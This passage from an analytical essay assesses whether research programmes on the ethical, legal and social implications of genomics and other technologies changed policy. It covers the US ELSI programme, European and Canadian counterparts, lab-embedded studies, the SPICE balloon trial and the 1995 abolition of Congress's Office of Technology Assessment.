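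ELSI research reached the Court through the Secretary's advisory committee, the successor to the body that the 1996 reviewers had proposed. According to Dolan and colleagues, the committee used ELSI findings in a report that became part of the evidence in the case.

The programme was slow to take up commercial questions. Hanna found that in its early years the Working Group left them off its agenda, partly because its members believed that other staff at the centre were handling them. She counted one grant on the genome project's effects on science, $100,000 in 1992 for a study of ties between universities and industry. Congress named patents in the 1993 law, and the programme paid for some early studies. But Boyer and McEwen write that it could not exert a major influence until after 2004, when it began to fund centres of excellence and found a team that understood the science, the law and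 the economics.

It is uncertain how much the evidence mattered to the justices. They had to decide whether isolating a gene counts as invention, and they relied on earlier rulings that products of nature are not patentable. Research on whether patents make tests scarce or expensive helps show whether the ruling was good policy, but it does not settle that legal question.

The research could have mattered more at earlier stages. In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of doctors, patients and scientific societies, and evidence of harm gave them reasons to bring the case. In 2010 the Justice Department broke with the Patent Office and argued that isolated genes should not be patentable. The advisory committee had finished its report earlier that year, so government lawyers could have relied on it, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

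The ruling's effect on people's lives is unusually clear, because other laboratories announced their own tests for the two genes within days. How much the research contributed to the ruling remains doubtful.

### Consent, donors and shared data

Jean McEwen, then one of the programme's directors, told Benowitz in 2014 that ELSI had had its greatest effect on how scientists conduct genomics research, and the record supports her.

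Researchers looking for genes often study large families, but the federal rules on human research did not cover how to do this. Researchers disagreed over whether to recruit a patient's cousins through her, and over what it means for someone to withdraw from a study of his family tree. Scientists and patients raised such questions at an ELSI conference in February 1991. A second meeting, in June 1992, revealed that research groups had each devised their own answers, many of which conflicted.

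NIH's office for protecting research subjects then brought geneticists and ELSI grantees together. Within about a year, the office had added a chapter to the guidebook that every research ethics board in the country receives. Just the rumour that guidance was coming led the University of Utah, Johns Hopkins University and NIH's hospital to write stricter policies. An alliance of patients' groups turned the chapter into a list of questions for families to ask.

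Juengst is describing his own success here, but Hanna, who criticised much else in the programme, also praised it for helping to develop sound research practices. The programme probably did make the difference, because the federal rules had existed for about twenty years and nobody had dealt with the problem.

In 1995 the project's scientists realised that most of the material for the first human genome sequence would come from a single person. Many of them saw no great problem, since they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars objected that someone might identify the donor, and that the donor and their relatives could then suffer. Staff at both agencies worked with the scientists on a procedure for recruiting more donors with proper consent, and issued guidance in 1996. Boyer and McEwen call this the first time the programme's expertise contributed directly to the project's day-to-day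 work. They concede that it may have slowed the sequencing.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had been preparing blood samples from a national health survey for genetic studies without asking the donors. Its researchers realised this as the debate over consent spread, held workshops with NIH and wrote a position paper that professional societies soon echoed. The NHGRI evaluators credited one of those workshops, which had depended on earlier ELSI research, with a fundamental shift in how geneticists regarded stored tissue.

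The evidence is more mixed for NIH's policy on sharing genomic data. The institute says that NIH drew on ELSI research about balancing privacy against scientific usefulness to develop the policy. Genome scientists already wanted to share data, so ELSI research is more likely to have affected the conditions for sharing than the decision to share. But geneticists outside the programme also gave a powerful argument for stricter conditions in 2008, by showing that they could detect one person's DNA in pooled results. NIH soon took such results off its public website.

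The programme did better with these rules than with insurance or patents because NIH could act on the findings itself, without a vote in Congress. It paid for the research, employed the people who wrote the guidance and funded most of the scientists who had to follow it.

The changes also suited the funder. Volunteers are more willing to give DNA to researchers who ask properly, and Juengst describes one rationale for the programme as "enlightened scientific self-interest". Some of the programme's scholars criticised the project. But participants in a 1991 workshop to set research priorities gave no rating to the question of whether the project should go ahead at all. Two of the programme's early grantees thought this was reasonable because they saw the project as the wrong funder for research on its own worth.

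Juengst's most striking example of ELSI work holding science back comes from a different project, the Human Genome Diversity Project, which planned to collect DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous populations. At a planning workshop in 1993, Bill Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant, correctly predicted that the project would meet political opposition in developing countries. By 1996 NIH and the Department of Energy had declined to go ahead until the organisers built better relations with the people they wanted to study.

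### What the evaluators counted

The 1996 reviewers examined the programme's structure. Another group of outside experts, appointed by the two agencies' advisory councils, reviewed the research itself and reported in 2000. By then the agencies had spent more than $76 million on over 285 projects. These had produced about 625 articles, books, websites, films and other products, or roughly one for every $120,000.

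The evaluators were mostly favourable. They judged that guidance on caring for people with inherited cancer risks "would almost certainly not have occurred", or would have been less careful, without a group of research teams that the institute brought together. This is plausible, because those teams wrote much of the guidance themselves.

But the evaluators also found that the programme had no effective way of tracking what grantees produced once their grants ended. They wanted more legal, historical and philosophical analysis, and more investigators from minority communities. They counted how often other scholars had cited the programme's articles, but warned that citation counts are a poor measure of an article's effect on practice or policy.

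The institute ended its centres of excellence in 2024, after twenty years. Two of its staff, Anstice and Kaufman (2024), assessed them in *Analysis of the Impact of NHGRI's Centers for Excellence in ELSI Research*, counting 11 centres, 518 peer-reviewed papers and 152 trainees. About a quarter of the trainees went on to win NIH grants for ELSI research, and another third worked in related fields. This is good evidence that the centres trained people who stayed in the field, although they may already have been keen on it.

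The evidence on policy is thinner. The 518 papers received 181 mentions in patents but only 114 in policy documents, so at most 22% of them were mentioned in a policy document. Anstice and Kaufman conclude that the centres influenced government, but a mention may be no more than a footnote. One of the centres' original goals was to translate research into fair and effective policies. The staff assessed teamwork across disciplines, training and lasting effects on the field, and they noted that NIH had never required an evaluation while the programme was running.

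From March 2009 to August 2012 the institute funded researchers at Johns Hopkins University to measure ELSI's influence on Congress. According to the grant's record on Grantome, a database of research grants, there had been several attempts to measure the programme's effect on policy but no systematic assessment. The team planned to build a database of everything that ELSI grants had produced, then search hearing testimony, bills and the reports of Congress's research agencies for the programme's scholars and their work. The grant was worth $99,149 in 2010.

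The team does not appear to have published its results. A complete count would have measured only uptake, but it would have shown how often Congress encountered this research and whether that changed over twenty years. The institute's latest review, which its advisers discussed in September 2025, covers the topics, populations and methods of more than 600 projects the programme funded, but contains little information about who used the research.

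### Is it fair to ask for laws?

In her critique, subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?", Hanna thought that the programme supported academic research well, but that articles in scholarly journals would not reach most policymakers. Grants were also too slow to inform policy. In April 1991 the programme invited proposals to study how doctors should offer a new test for carriers of the cystic fibrosis gene, and the teams started work in 1992. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the argument over its use had died down. Hanna expected the results to add little to the policy debate and could not see which policymakers would read them.

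She was wrong about the audience. In 1997 an expert panel that NIH had convened used the results to make recommendations on cystic fibrosis testing, and the professional bodies for obstetricians and medical geneticists based their guidelines on those recommendations. The delay she described was real, though, since the recommendations came six years after the call for proposals and the guidelines took longer.

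Juengst replied to such critics that the programme was never meant to be a commission. He thought it should build a body of knowledge and a community of people able to use it, much as the genome project built tools for biologists and left the cures to others. He called this an "un-commission". Historians, philosophers and patients would take part in policy debates that nobody could have planned for, as Schneider did. Juengst also noted that most people who complained about ELSI's lack of a policy mechanism were campaigning for a new national bioethics body, and so had a reason to find fault with the programme.

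This is a good defence of most individual grants, since nobody should expect a history of eugenics to produce a statute. It is less convincing for the programme as a whole, because the institute advertises a law, a court ruling and a federal policy as the programme's impact. It is fair to ask what evidence supports those claims.

Other critics argue that scholars who study the implications of a technology before it exists tend to exaggerate its harms, and that this "ethics hype" can frighten the public and lead to bad policy. The 2008 Act gives them some support, since Congress legislated against a harm that few people had measured. Boyer and McEwen answer that the work that seemed most speculative has often been the most influential. Projects on altering inherited genes, for example, looked fanciful in the 1990s but now inform the debate over gene editing.

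They may be right, but they ran the programme and are picking the successes in hindsight. A fairer test would count how many of all the speculative projects from the early 1990s anyone has used since. The programme's poor records would make that difficult.

The best-documented successes, the employment guidance and the rules for family studies, came about because particular people, besides writing articles, took a question to a particular office and kept pursuing it. In 2005, eight years after the Working Group ended, the programme's advisers still listed turning research into something policymakers could use among its "persistent challenges".

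## What happened when other fields copied the idea?

Canada began paying for research on the ethical and legal side of genetics in 1992, two years after the American programme started. The Netherlands, Norway and the UK followed in the early 2000s, and governments then funded similar research on nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Most of these programmes produced articles, trained researchers and held public events, but left little evidence that they changed anyone's decisions. In the exceptions, either a researcher was present while a scientist was still choosing what to do, or a funder could stop an experiment from going ahead until the scientists had met its conditions.

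### Genomics in four countries

The Dutch came closest to the American rule. According to Dolan and colleagues, their government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and earmarked 4 per cent, about €7.6 million, for studies of its social, ethical, economic and legal aspects. The Netherlands Genomics Initiative, which ran the programme, later raised the share to 5 per cent. It spent €560 million over more than a decade, so the societal share came to about €28 million. The American programme now spends that much in little more than a year.

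Some of this money went to scholars who proposed their own projects. The rest paid for a national centre in Nijmegen, which opened in 2004. Its first budget was €8 million for 20 projects over four years, according to Nelis in *Genomics & Society*. The director, the philosopher Hub Zwart, wanted his researchers to work close to the science, and some had desks in or beside the genomics laboratories. A committee that reviewed the whole genomics initiative in 2011 thought this closeness was an important reason for the centre's success and recommended the approach to other research programmes.

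One of the four aims of the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences was to strengthen the governance of genomics. Its closing report, *Harvesting Results Preparing for the Future* (2013), gives figures for articles, lectures and public debates, and for the 110,573 people, most of them school pupils, who visited the centre's mobile DNA laboratories. Evidence about governance is harder to find in the report. Wybo Dondorp and Guido de Wert wrote their summary as a letter to the health minister, advising that reading a healthy person's whole genome would bring little benefit until doctors could tailor prevention and treatment to it. Zwart, who wrote the report, notes that the centre's researchers presented findings to bodies such as the Health Council of the Netherlands, but he doesn't record what the council or the minister did next.

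The reviewers may still have been right to praise the centre. They were judging how well it brought disciplines together and put societal questions on the research agenda, and it seems to have done both.

The centre's grant was a set-aside from the genomics money, so it ended when that money did in 2013. The American programme has lasted because Congress attached it to a permanent institute. The Dutch centre's legacy was mostly its people: six of its researchers had become professors, three had started consultancies, and the senior researchers kept meeting as a network.

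From 2002, Norway's research council reserved 3 to 5 per cent of its genomics programme for research on ethical, legal and social aspects, and ran a separate programme for such research alongside it. Europeans usually call this work ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications". The council proposed to spend 63 million kroner, about €8 million, on a second ELSA programme for 2008 to 2014 that added nanotechnology and neurotechnology. In its plan, *Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects of Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Neurotechnology* (2008), the council admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated Norwegian ELSA research. It then decided to judge the new programme on the methods the programme helped to develop, "not on its impact on political processes/society".

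This was at least candid, but it meant that the council had no plan to find out whether officials used any of the work.

The separate programme ended in 2014. Since then ELSA work has depended on the council's biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes, which give it 2 to 5 per cent of their funds, according to Dolan and colleagues. *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?* (Forsberg, 2014) reports on a conference where Norwegian researchers discussed how to survive the change. Forsberg warned that scientists might treat them as an add-on to the "real" research. The researchers could look for laboratories that already liked such work, but Forsberg pointed out that the most hostile laboratories need it most. A speaker told the researchers that they had to show an effect beyond academia, and the discussion made clear that they were finding this difficult.

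Canada had taken the same route earlier. Genome Canada, a non-profit that distributes federal genomics money, started its own programme in 2000, adding economics and the environment to the usual ethical, legal and social topics. It later expected teams applying for its largest grants to include such research. This gives a lawyer or an economist a reason to talk to geneticists every month, but it can also leave her dependent on a project leader who is mainly interested in the genetics.

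The UK had no set-aside. Its social science funder, the Economic and Social Research Council, paid for three research centres from its own budget and added a Genomics Forum in Edinburgh. The Forum did no research. It was meant to connect the centres with scientists, policymakers and the public, a job that nobody clearly had in the American programme. The network and the Forum closed in about 2013. The Genomics Forum blog reported that Steve Sturdy hoped some "Forum-ness" would live on in the centres.

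The council then commissioned an evaluation. The University of Edinburgh's *Impact evaluations of genomic centres* describes the method: for each centre, evaluators would take three cases, trace how a finding led to its effects, and compare the researchers' account with that of the intended users. Asking users is better than counting citations, but three cases per centre can show only that influence happened, not how often. The evaluators also began work in 2014, too late for the network to learn from them.

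### Nanotechnology, without a fixed share

In the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, the US Congress told federal agencies to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns while developing the technology. One concern it named was the use of nanotechnology to build artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. The agencies had to fund research on these concerns, combine it with technical research where possible, and hold public events such as citizens' panels. Congress did not reserve a percentage of the budget for this work.

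The National Science Foundation responded by funding two university centres in 2005. Arizona State University received $6.2 million for the first five years and the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million. Together they received about $2.2 million a year, roughly 0.2 per cent of the more than $1 billion a year the government was spending on nanotechnology. Agencies also paid for other societal work, but not on the scale of the genome rule. The foundation renewed both grants in 2010, and the centres wound down about five years later.

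The Santa Barbara centre studied the history of the field, its spread around the world and how people perceive its risks. The Arizona centre organised a national forum in 2008, in which groups of citizens at six sites discussed whether and how to use new technologies to enhance human abilities. They wrote thoughtful recommendations, but no agency had promised to respond. It is hard to name a regulation that either centre changed. There may have been few decisions for them to advise on, because nanotechnology produced better sunscreens and computer chips long before any of the more dramatic possibilities.

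Arizona's clearest effects were on scientists at their benches.

### Questions at the laboratory bench

Erik Fisher, a researcher at the Arizona centre, had spent 33 months in a laboratory asking its staff about their decisions, and thought this had made them more alert to the consequences of their work without slowing it. He and the centre's director, David Guston, wanted to know whether much shorter visits would have the same effect elsewhere. According to *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a project page from their research group, CSPO, the National Science Foundation gave them $540,000 in 2009 for 20 studies. They planned to send each of ten doctoral students to two comparable laboratories in different places. Other researchers joined, bringing the total to 30 studies in 13 countries, or about $18,000 of the grant for each study.

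The visitors came from fields such as philosophy, anthropology and political science. Each would ideally spend 12 weeks in a laboratory working on, say, nanotechnology or neuroscience. The visitor regularly took a scientist through a series of questions about a choice he was making, such as what he was trying to achieve, what was going wrong, what else he could do and whom the work might affect. She brought no list of ethical topics and could not demand changes.

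Scientists often replied that there was nothing to discuss. In the annual report *STIR* (Fisher and Guston 2012), a laboratory director told Shannon Conley, one of the students, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later a member of the same group reached the end of the questions and said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

The changes that followed were mostly small. After another visitor, Daan Schuurbiers, asked about safety in a presentation, several people started wearing their lab coats again. A genetics group that Conley visited began a newsletter for patients. A researcher testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates found nothing in the wet part of the cycle, but got much more revealing results after switching to the dry part. Another laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process.

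In the most instructive case, a researcher in an environmental engineering laboratory told his visitor that discussing how the group disposed of nanomaterials was "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they counted as hazardous. The group couldn't agree. The researcher could change his own habits, but whether nanomaterials are hazardous waste was up to a regulator, and the visitor had no way to raise the question with one.

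The project's final report, on Grantome, states that 93 per cent of the studies found that scientists came to see their work differently and that 66 per cent recorded a change in procedures or research direction. There was no control group of laboratories without a visitor. The nearest thing to one is an accident of the fieldwork, because some visitors relied on Fisher's questions and others used them rarely or preferred their own methods. The published percentages convert into these numbers of studies:

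| Use of the questions to structure conversations | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

If the questions had made no difference, the chance of all 20 changes falling among the 22 studies that used them would be about 1 in 130,000. So luck doesn't explain the pattern, but at least two things besides the questions' influence could. First, visitors chose whether to use the questions, which must have been easier to use in friendly laboratories, and those laboratories would also have been readier to change. Second, the person who asked the questions also recorded the results. Laboratories change their plans all the time, and someone who goes through a scientist's choices every week will notice changes that a visitor without the questions would miss.

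A stronger design would have chosen at random which laboratories got the questions and had the recording done by someone who didn't know which ones they were. The project is good evidence that regular questions can change what scientists do, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

Eighteen months after Schuurbiers left the second laboratory he had visited, its director said that only some of the changes had lasted. He thought they survived only where they matched what the graduate student already wanted from the research. Fisher and Guston found that the scientists considered most of the changes productive. None of their examples involved a scientist giving up a project, or a result he wanted, for the sake of outsiders.

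### A balloon that never flew

British researchers faced a harder choice with SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million publicly funded project to find out whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. Most of the work was computer modelling and laboratory tests, but the engineers also wanted to tether a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up a hose to it. They would have sprayed about two bathtubs of water, too little to affect the climate, but the test would have been the country's first field trial of equipment for geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

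The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, made the trial conditional on a review by a panel that included social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an engineer and someone from an environmental group. In June 2011 the panel judged that the team had met two of its five criteria, by dealing with the safety risks and complying with the regulations. It wanted the team to do more work on the other three: explaining the purpose of the trial clearly, thinking through where the technology might lead, and finding out what the public and interested groups thought.

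The team had planned to fly the balloon that October, but in late September the council postponed the flight to allow time for this work. By then campaigners led by the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that opposes geoengineering, were pressing ministers to cancel the flight.

Matthew Watson, the Bristol volcanologist who led SPICE, called off the trial in May 2012. He gave two main reasons. Before the project began, people connected with it had applied for a patent on similar technology, which created a possible conflict of interest in research that was supposed to serve the public. There were also no agreed rules for outdoor geoengineering experiments, and he thought it was wrong to go first. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

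The review panel delayed the trial but did not stop it, although people often say it did. Without the review, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, seven months before Watson made his decision. The campaigners might have stopped the flight anyway, so the review doesn't deserve all the credit or blame.

It is less clear whether the outcome was good. The patent showed that the panel's questions about the purpose of the equipment were reasonable. Still, the engineers lost data from a harmless test involving two bathtubs of water, and a critic could say that social scientists had held up physics. The council could insist on answers because it had made the flight depend on them, whereas the visitor in the laboratory studies had to rely on the scientists' goodwill.

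### The anthropologist who resigned

Goodwill did not last at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), which the National Science Foundation set up in 2006, led by the University of California, Berkeley. Synthetic biologists try to engineer living things from standard genetic parts. The foundation wanted the centre to include a "social implications" component, but *We have never been ELSI researchers* (Myskja, Nydal and Myhr, 2014) reports that neither its officials nor the lead scientists were clear about what that meant. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist who had been observing the field, was somewhat surprised when they asked him to take part.

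Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett called their part of the centre "human practices". They thought the genome project's funders had allowed ELSI research only if it dealt with consequences and stayed out of the science. They planned instead to work with the biologists while the research was still taking shape, and described this as a "post-ELSI" programme.

Rabinow had resigned by October 2011. In a news report that month, he said he was fed up with the scientists' indifference to their responsibility to society, which was paying them "to manipulate life". The report also mentions complaints that the centre was doing too little to prevent a biological disaster. I have relied on extracts from the report in GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). GMWatch campaigns against genetic engineering, and the extracts it chose give mainly Rabinow's side. The biologists may have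 felt that they had asked for help with safety and public concerns and got an anthropological critique of themselves. Rabinow and Bennett later wrote a book about the experiment, *Designing Human Practices* (2012).

The centre kept working on the subject. A biographical note from the National Academies mentions a "Policy and Practices" component, and the social scientists who ran it were more interested in policy and security than in rethinking what biologists do. But the wider problem remained unsettled, and in *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects*, Oye, Palmer and Evans (2019) were still advising the foundation on how to set up such collaborations.

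Personalities probably played a part in the breakdown, but Rabinow was also asking for more than Fisher's students did. They asked a scientist to think again about a choice and left the decision to him. Rabinow wanted a large research centre to take on a responsibility that its leaders did not feel they had, and he had nothing to bargain with except his own presence. If embedded researchers get on well when they ask for little, the success rate from the 30 laboratories is a poor guide to what happens when acting on a finding would require the hosts to give something up.

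Another suspicion is that researchers who stay on good terms with their hosts do so by avoiding awkward subjects. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, told Congress that people who study the ethics of new technologies drift towards "the more comfortable, even trivial questions". Myskja and two colleagues fairly reply that he gave no evidence. They accept that some researchers surely do this, but say that this reveals little about the field and that a claim about most researchers would have to be shown. They don't conclude that closeness is harmless, however. They criticised the Norwegian research council for asking only for collaborative projects, because that shut out other kinds of work, and they argue that people outside a project must examine it too.

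### Responsible research and innovation in Europe

The European Union tried the collaborative idea on a far larger scale. It made "responsible research and innovation" a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. René von Schomberg, the European Commission official who did most to define the idea, described a process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other". The aim was to settle the purpose of research while it was under way, so that fewer people would object to the products.

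Nobody can check a grant application for mutual responsiveness, and the Commission turned the idea into a list: public engagement, open access to results, gender equality, ethics and science education. It gave a sub-programme called Science with and for Society about €460 million, or 0.6 per cent of the total, to promote them. Zwart, whose Dutch centre hoped to win some of the money, wondered whether the policy's emphasis on jobs and marketable products meant there would be questions that researchers like him were no longer supposed to ask.

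The Commission paid for a monitoring project, which produced 36 indicators for comparing member states on matters such as open-access publishing and the place of women in research. Because these indicators describe a country's whole research system, they can't show whether the policy changed what any Horizon 2020 team did. Many of them would have changed without the policy, since open-access publishing was growing everywhere.

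A more direct test came from a 2020 analysis in *Science*, in which Novitzky and colleagues examined how Horizon 2020 itself had applied the policy. They found no consistent integration of ethics, open access or public engagement across the programme. This is what one would expect if applicants with strong scientific proposals could win grants without taking the theme seriously.

Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, has no separate sub-programme for science and society, and responsible research and innovation is no longer one of its main themes. Several items on the list are nevertheless requirements. Applicants still go through an ethics review, and grant-holders must still make their publications free to read. Since 2022, universities and public research bodies have also needed a gender equality plan to be eligible for funding. The Commission only encourages public engagement,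 the item closest to von Schomberg's original idea.

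## Why did Congress abolish its technology assessment office?

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) normally began a study after a congressional committee had asked for it, whereas scholars in the genome programme and its imitators usually finished a study and then looked for someone to act on it. Both parties helped to run the OTA, its reports sold well, and several European countries copied it, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The new Republican majority wanted a visible cut in Congress's own budget, and too few members needed the OTA enough to protect it. Opponents also called it slow, biased and redundant, but those complaints were less important reasons for its closure.

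### How the office worked

In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that members had to take the government's big science programmes largely on faith. The president had agencies of experts, while Congress often relied on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress's rivalry with the president did more to create the OTA than public worry about pollution did. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who proposed the office, cared about both. Opponents in industry called the idea "technology arrestment", and some members of Congress feared a body that would make policy for them. Supporters reassured them by promising that the office would only supply information.

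The OTA's bipartisan board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner. The board's chair alternated between the two chambers. Most studies began with a committee chair's request, so an ordinary member with a question had to persuade a committee chair to request a study or turn to a larger agency. These were mainly the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending.

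A full study usually took 18 months to two years. The staff assembled a panel that included people with opposing interests, then wrote a report that could run to hundreds of pages. It set out several policies Congress could adopt and their likely consequences, without recommending one. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by the New York Republican who led the fight to save the office, reports that several hundred outsiders took part in studies each year, and as many as 1,500 in some years. A 1975 study of offshore energy involved nearly 15,000 people.

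The OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. By the 1990s it was releasing about 50 a year on an annual budget of about $22 million, or roughly $440,000 each. Houghton counted between 30 and 60 committees and subcommittees that used the OTA every year.

The office was better at engineering and economics than at the effects that are hardest to measure. Houghton, who admired it, listed the dominance of technical skills among its weaknesses. In a study for the Woodrow Wilson Center, Richard Sclove thought its reports gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because somebody always has to judge which effects are worth studying. He also criticised the office for treating ethical and social implications inconsistently.

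The office was politically clumsy at first. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then gave up its say in hiring and in choosing panels. John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, made staying out of party fights a priority, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

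### What its reports changed

The best-known claim of the OTA's influence is that its study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers helped save $368 million, which would have funded the office for almost 17 years. James Walsh, a New York Republican, made the claim in a written statement in the 21 June 1995 debate on the office's future (Congressional Record, 1995).

Walsh did not explain how he divided the credit, and budget officials might have trimmed the purchase anyway. But even if the OTA deserved only a tenth of it, about $37 million, that one study would have covered the office's costs for 20 months. Congress could also easily act on such a finding because it sets the agency's budget.

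Walsh's second example was Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. OTA reports supported breast cancer screening for the elderly, while another OTA study found that cholesterol screening for them would be prohibitively expensive. Medicare began paying for screening mammograms in 1991 but did not cover routine cholesterol tests until 2005. This is consistent with Congress taking OTA's findings seriously, but it could also have happened without anyone in Congress reading them if breast cancer campaigners were better organised.

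The third case concerns equipment that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft. CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet by a group that Ralph Nader founded and that wants the office back, credits a February 1989 report with leading Congress to update the law requiring airliners to carry this equipment. Congress had already passed the requirement in 1987, so the report cannot have caused it. The 1989 change gave airlines about two more years to comply. Moving a deadline is a smaller achievement than creating a safety rule, but a more believable one for a technical study.

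Some of the other claims are weaker. The same fact sheet links a 1994 OTA paper on the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells to a 1998 bill on care for Gulf War veterans, but the bill came four years after the paper, and veterans had been pressing for help throughout. Houghton wrote that one study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, but that doesn't show that the study changed any of them or helped any of them pass.

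There is better evidence that legislators used the OTA's work than that it changed their decisions. Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1995 that the telephone industry and the FBI had given very different estimates of what it would cost to keep wiretaps working on new networks. Neither he nor his staff had time to find out who was right, so he asked the OTA, which had already given him preliminary results. Oxley sat on the office's board and wanted to save it, but he had commissioned the study and was speaking from first-hand experience. Few legislators have given similar accounts of the genome programme's research.

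Some reports became useful much later. In 1975 the OTA published a study of how to prevent oil spills from tankers, which it reissued in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

The office could also miss the most important question. It never assessed the superconducting super collider, an enormous particle accelerator in Texas that Congress agreed to build in the 1980s and cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Ron Packard, the California Republican who led the case against the office in the House, said that it had refused to. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, told colleagues that the committee chairmen already favoured the collider and did not want a study (Congressional Record, 20 July 1995). Neither man produced a document to support his account.

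Hollings's version fits the rules better, though the director could have proposed a study to the board himself. If Hollings was right, the arrangement that guaranteed the OTA an audience in Congress also let Congress avoid findings it didn't want.

### The missile defence paper

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The next year the OTA published a background paper on the plan by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter judged that a near-perfect shield was too unlikely for the government to base its policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper.

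Gibbons sent the paper to three reviewers, who praised it and told him not to withdraw it, and he did not. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, then accused at least one division of the OTA of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balanced analysis. It also alleged that Carter had disclosed sensitive information and that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. Specialists at the Pentagon's missile defence office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed some of the technical work. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, was still calling the OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

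The complaint about the reviewers has some merit, because approval from three people who already doubted the project would not prove much. But the paper's main judgment was sound, and the Initiative ended in 1993 without producing such a shield. The Heritage paper was also less hostile than its reputation suggests. It found the OTA's quality controls generally as careful as those of Congress's other agencies, and it called for a review by Congress.

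The dispute did not cripple the office. Republicans controlled the Senate in 1984 and kept funding it. Its inflation-adjusted budget peaked in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Resentment could still have lingered among conservatives for a decade, and a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* attributed Republican opposition to reviving the OTA mainly to the belief that it was biased.

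### Six weeks in 1995

Before the 1994 elections, House Republicans promised in their manifesto, the Contract with America, to cut committee staffs by a third and reduce Congress's own budget. Wayne Allard, a Colorado Republican, repeated the pledge on the House floor in February 1995 (Congressional Record, 1995). The pledge did not mention the OTA, but once the party had won both chambers, its leaders announced that they would abolish the office. Senate Republicans suggested that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the OTA's duties.

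The House Appropriations Committee finished its bill on 15 June 1995. The bill cut spending on the House and Congress's agencies by $155 million, or 8.2 per cent, and gave the OTA no money. Packard, who managed the bill, called it important "in a symbolic sense" and noted that it covered about 0.1 per cent of the federal budget. In Greenberg (1995), *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill*, the Heritage Foundation welcomed the abolition of "unnecessary offices".

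On 21 June Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring $18.6 million for the office. Houghton offered a compromise that would abolish the OTA as a separate body but give the Congressional Research Service $15 million to carry on its work, cutting 50 of the 190 jobs. The money would come from the Library of Congress, to which the service belongs. The House accepted Houghton's version in place of Fazio's and then had to vote on whether to put it into the bill.

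The proposal failed by one vote. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had closed the vote while two Democrats were still trying to cast theirs, and the chamber erupted. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), an American Institute of Physics news bulletin, reports that the leaders agreed the next day to cancel the result and hold the vote again. This time the proposal passed.

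| Date in 1995 | What members voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June, House | Replace Fazio's proposal with Houghton's transfer to the Congressional Research Service | 228–201, accepted |
| 21 June, House | Put the transfer into the bill | 213–214, rejected, then cancelled |
| 22 June, House | The same question again | 220–204, accepted |
| 20 July, Senate | Set aside Hollings's proposal to save the office | 54–45, set aside |
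| 6 September, House | Approve the final compromise bill, with money only for closing the office | 305–101, approved |

The House did vote to keep the work going, as the table shows, although the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history says the amendment to transfer funds and staff "was not passed". The official account of the revote, in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), lists each member's vote and ends "the amendment, as amended, was agreed to". The 2020 history also quotes a Senate committee's statement that the House had adopted the transfer. "Was not passed" may refer to the cancelled vote, or may mean that the transfer never became law.

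The Senate committee removed the transfer on 18 July, arguing that the two bodies had very different purposes and methods and that a merger would harm the Congressional Research Service. Two days later Hollings and five colleagues from both parties proposed $15 million for the OTA, along with a plan to merge it with the General Accounting Office and the Government Printing Office by 2002 (AIP, *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee*, 1995). Connie Mack, the Florida Republican in charge of the bill, objected that the plan would take another $7 million from the General Accounting Office, which was already losing $68 million. His motion to set the proposal aside passed.

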